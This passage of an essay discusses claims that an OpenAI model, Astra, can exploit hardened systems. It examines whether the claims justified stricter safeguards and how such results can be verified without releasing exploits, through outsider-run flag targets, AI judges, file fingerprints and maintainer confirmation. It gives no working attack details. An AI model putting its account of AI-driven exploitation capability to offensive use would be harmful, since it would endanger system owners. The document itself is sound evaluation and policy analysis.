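The evidence shows that Astra can break into at least two hardened systems. "Many" is a plausible extrapolation, because a browser and an operating system are very different targets and the model also did well on a wide range of easier ones. OpenAI was right to apply the stricter safeguards before it had tested dozens of systems, because missing safeguards could allow severe harm, which is worse than the delay and inconvenience of needless ones. The second condition, which does not mention many systems, might also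 have justified the decision. But a company can cross this threshold on the basis of two examples, so readers should not later treat crossing it as proof that the model can exploit most hardened systems.

### Checking a result without publishing the exploit

OpenAI withheld the products' names, their detailed configurations and the workings of the exploits because some systems might still have the flaws. This is responsible, but it means the public has to trust the company's account. There are several ways to reduce how much trust is needed.

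One way to check such a claim is to let an outsider control the target. The outsider prepares a machine with a hidden flag, as in ExploitGym, and the developer's exploit has to capture the flag. This proves that the attack worked on a machine the developer did not set up. For a remote attack, the outsider doesn't need the exploit file, although they could record the traffic. A local exploit has to run on the target, so the developer must trust whoever operates the machine not to copy the exploit.

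Someone also has to check that the exploit used the intended flaw. AI judges can do much of this privately. Wang and colleagues had two of them assess 313 successful attempts from ExploitGym. The judges agreed on 294, which left 19 for human reviewers.

A cryptographic fingerprint can show that an exploit ran unchanged. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and any edit to the file produces a different code. The developer publishes the fingerprint before anyone draws the test builds, and the tester checks the file against it before every run. Once fixes are available, the developer can publish the exploit so that anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint.

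Maintainers can also confirm part of a claim, because they receive the report privately, can reproduce the flaw and know which releases contain the faulty code. Their confirmation is good evidence that the flaw is real and that the listed versions are affected. To confirm the exploit's reliability or coverage, they would have to run it on several builds, which they have little reason to do once they know how to fix the flaw.

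Testers can publish much of what readers need to judge a claim while giving attackers very little help. They can report how many systems they tested, how they chose them, how many runs they did and what caused the failures. OpenAI could have published how many hardened systems Astra attempted, and how often each finished exploit worked, without naming any products.
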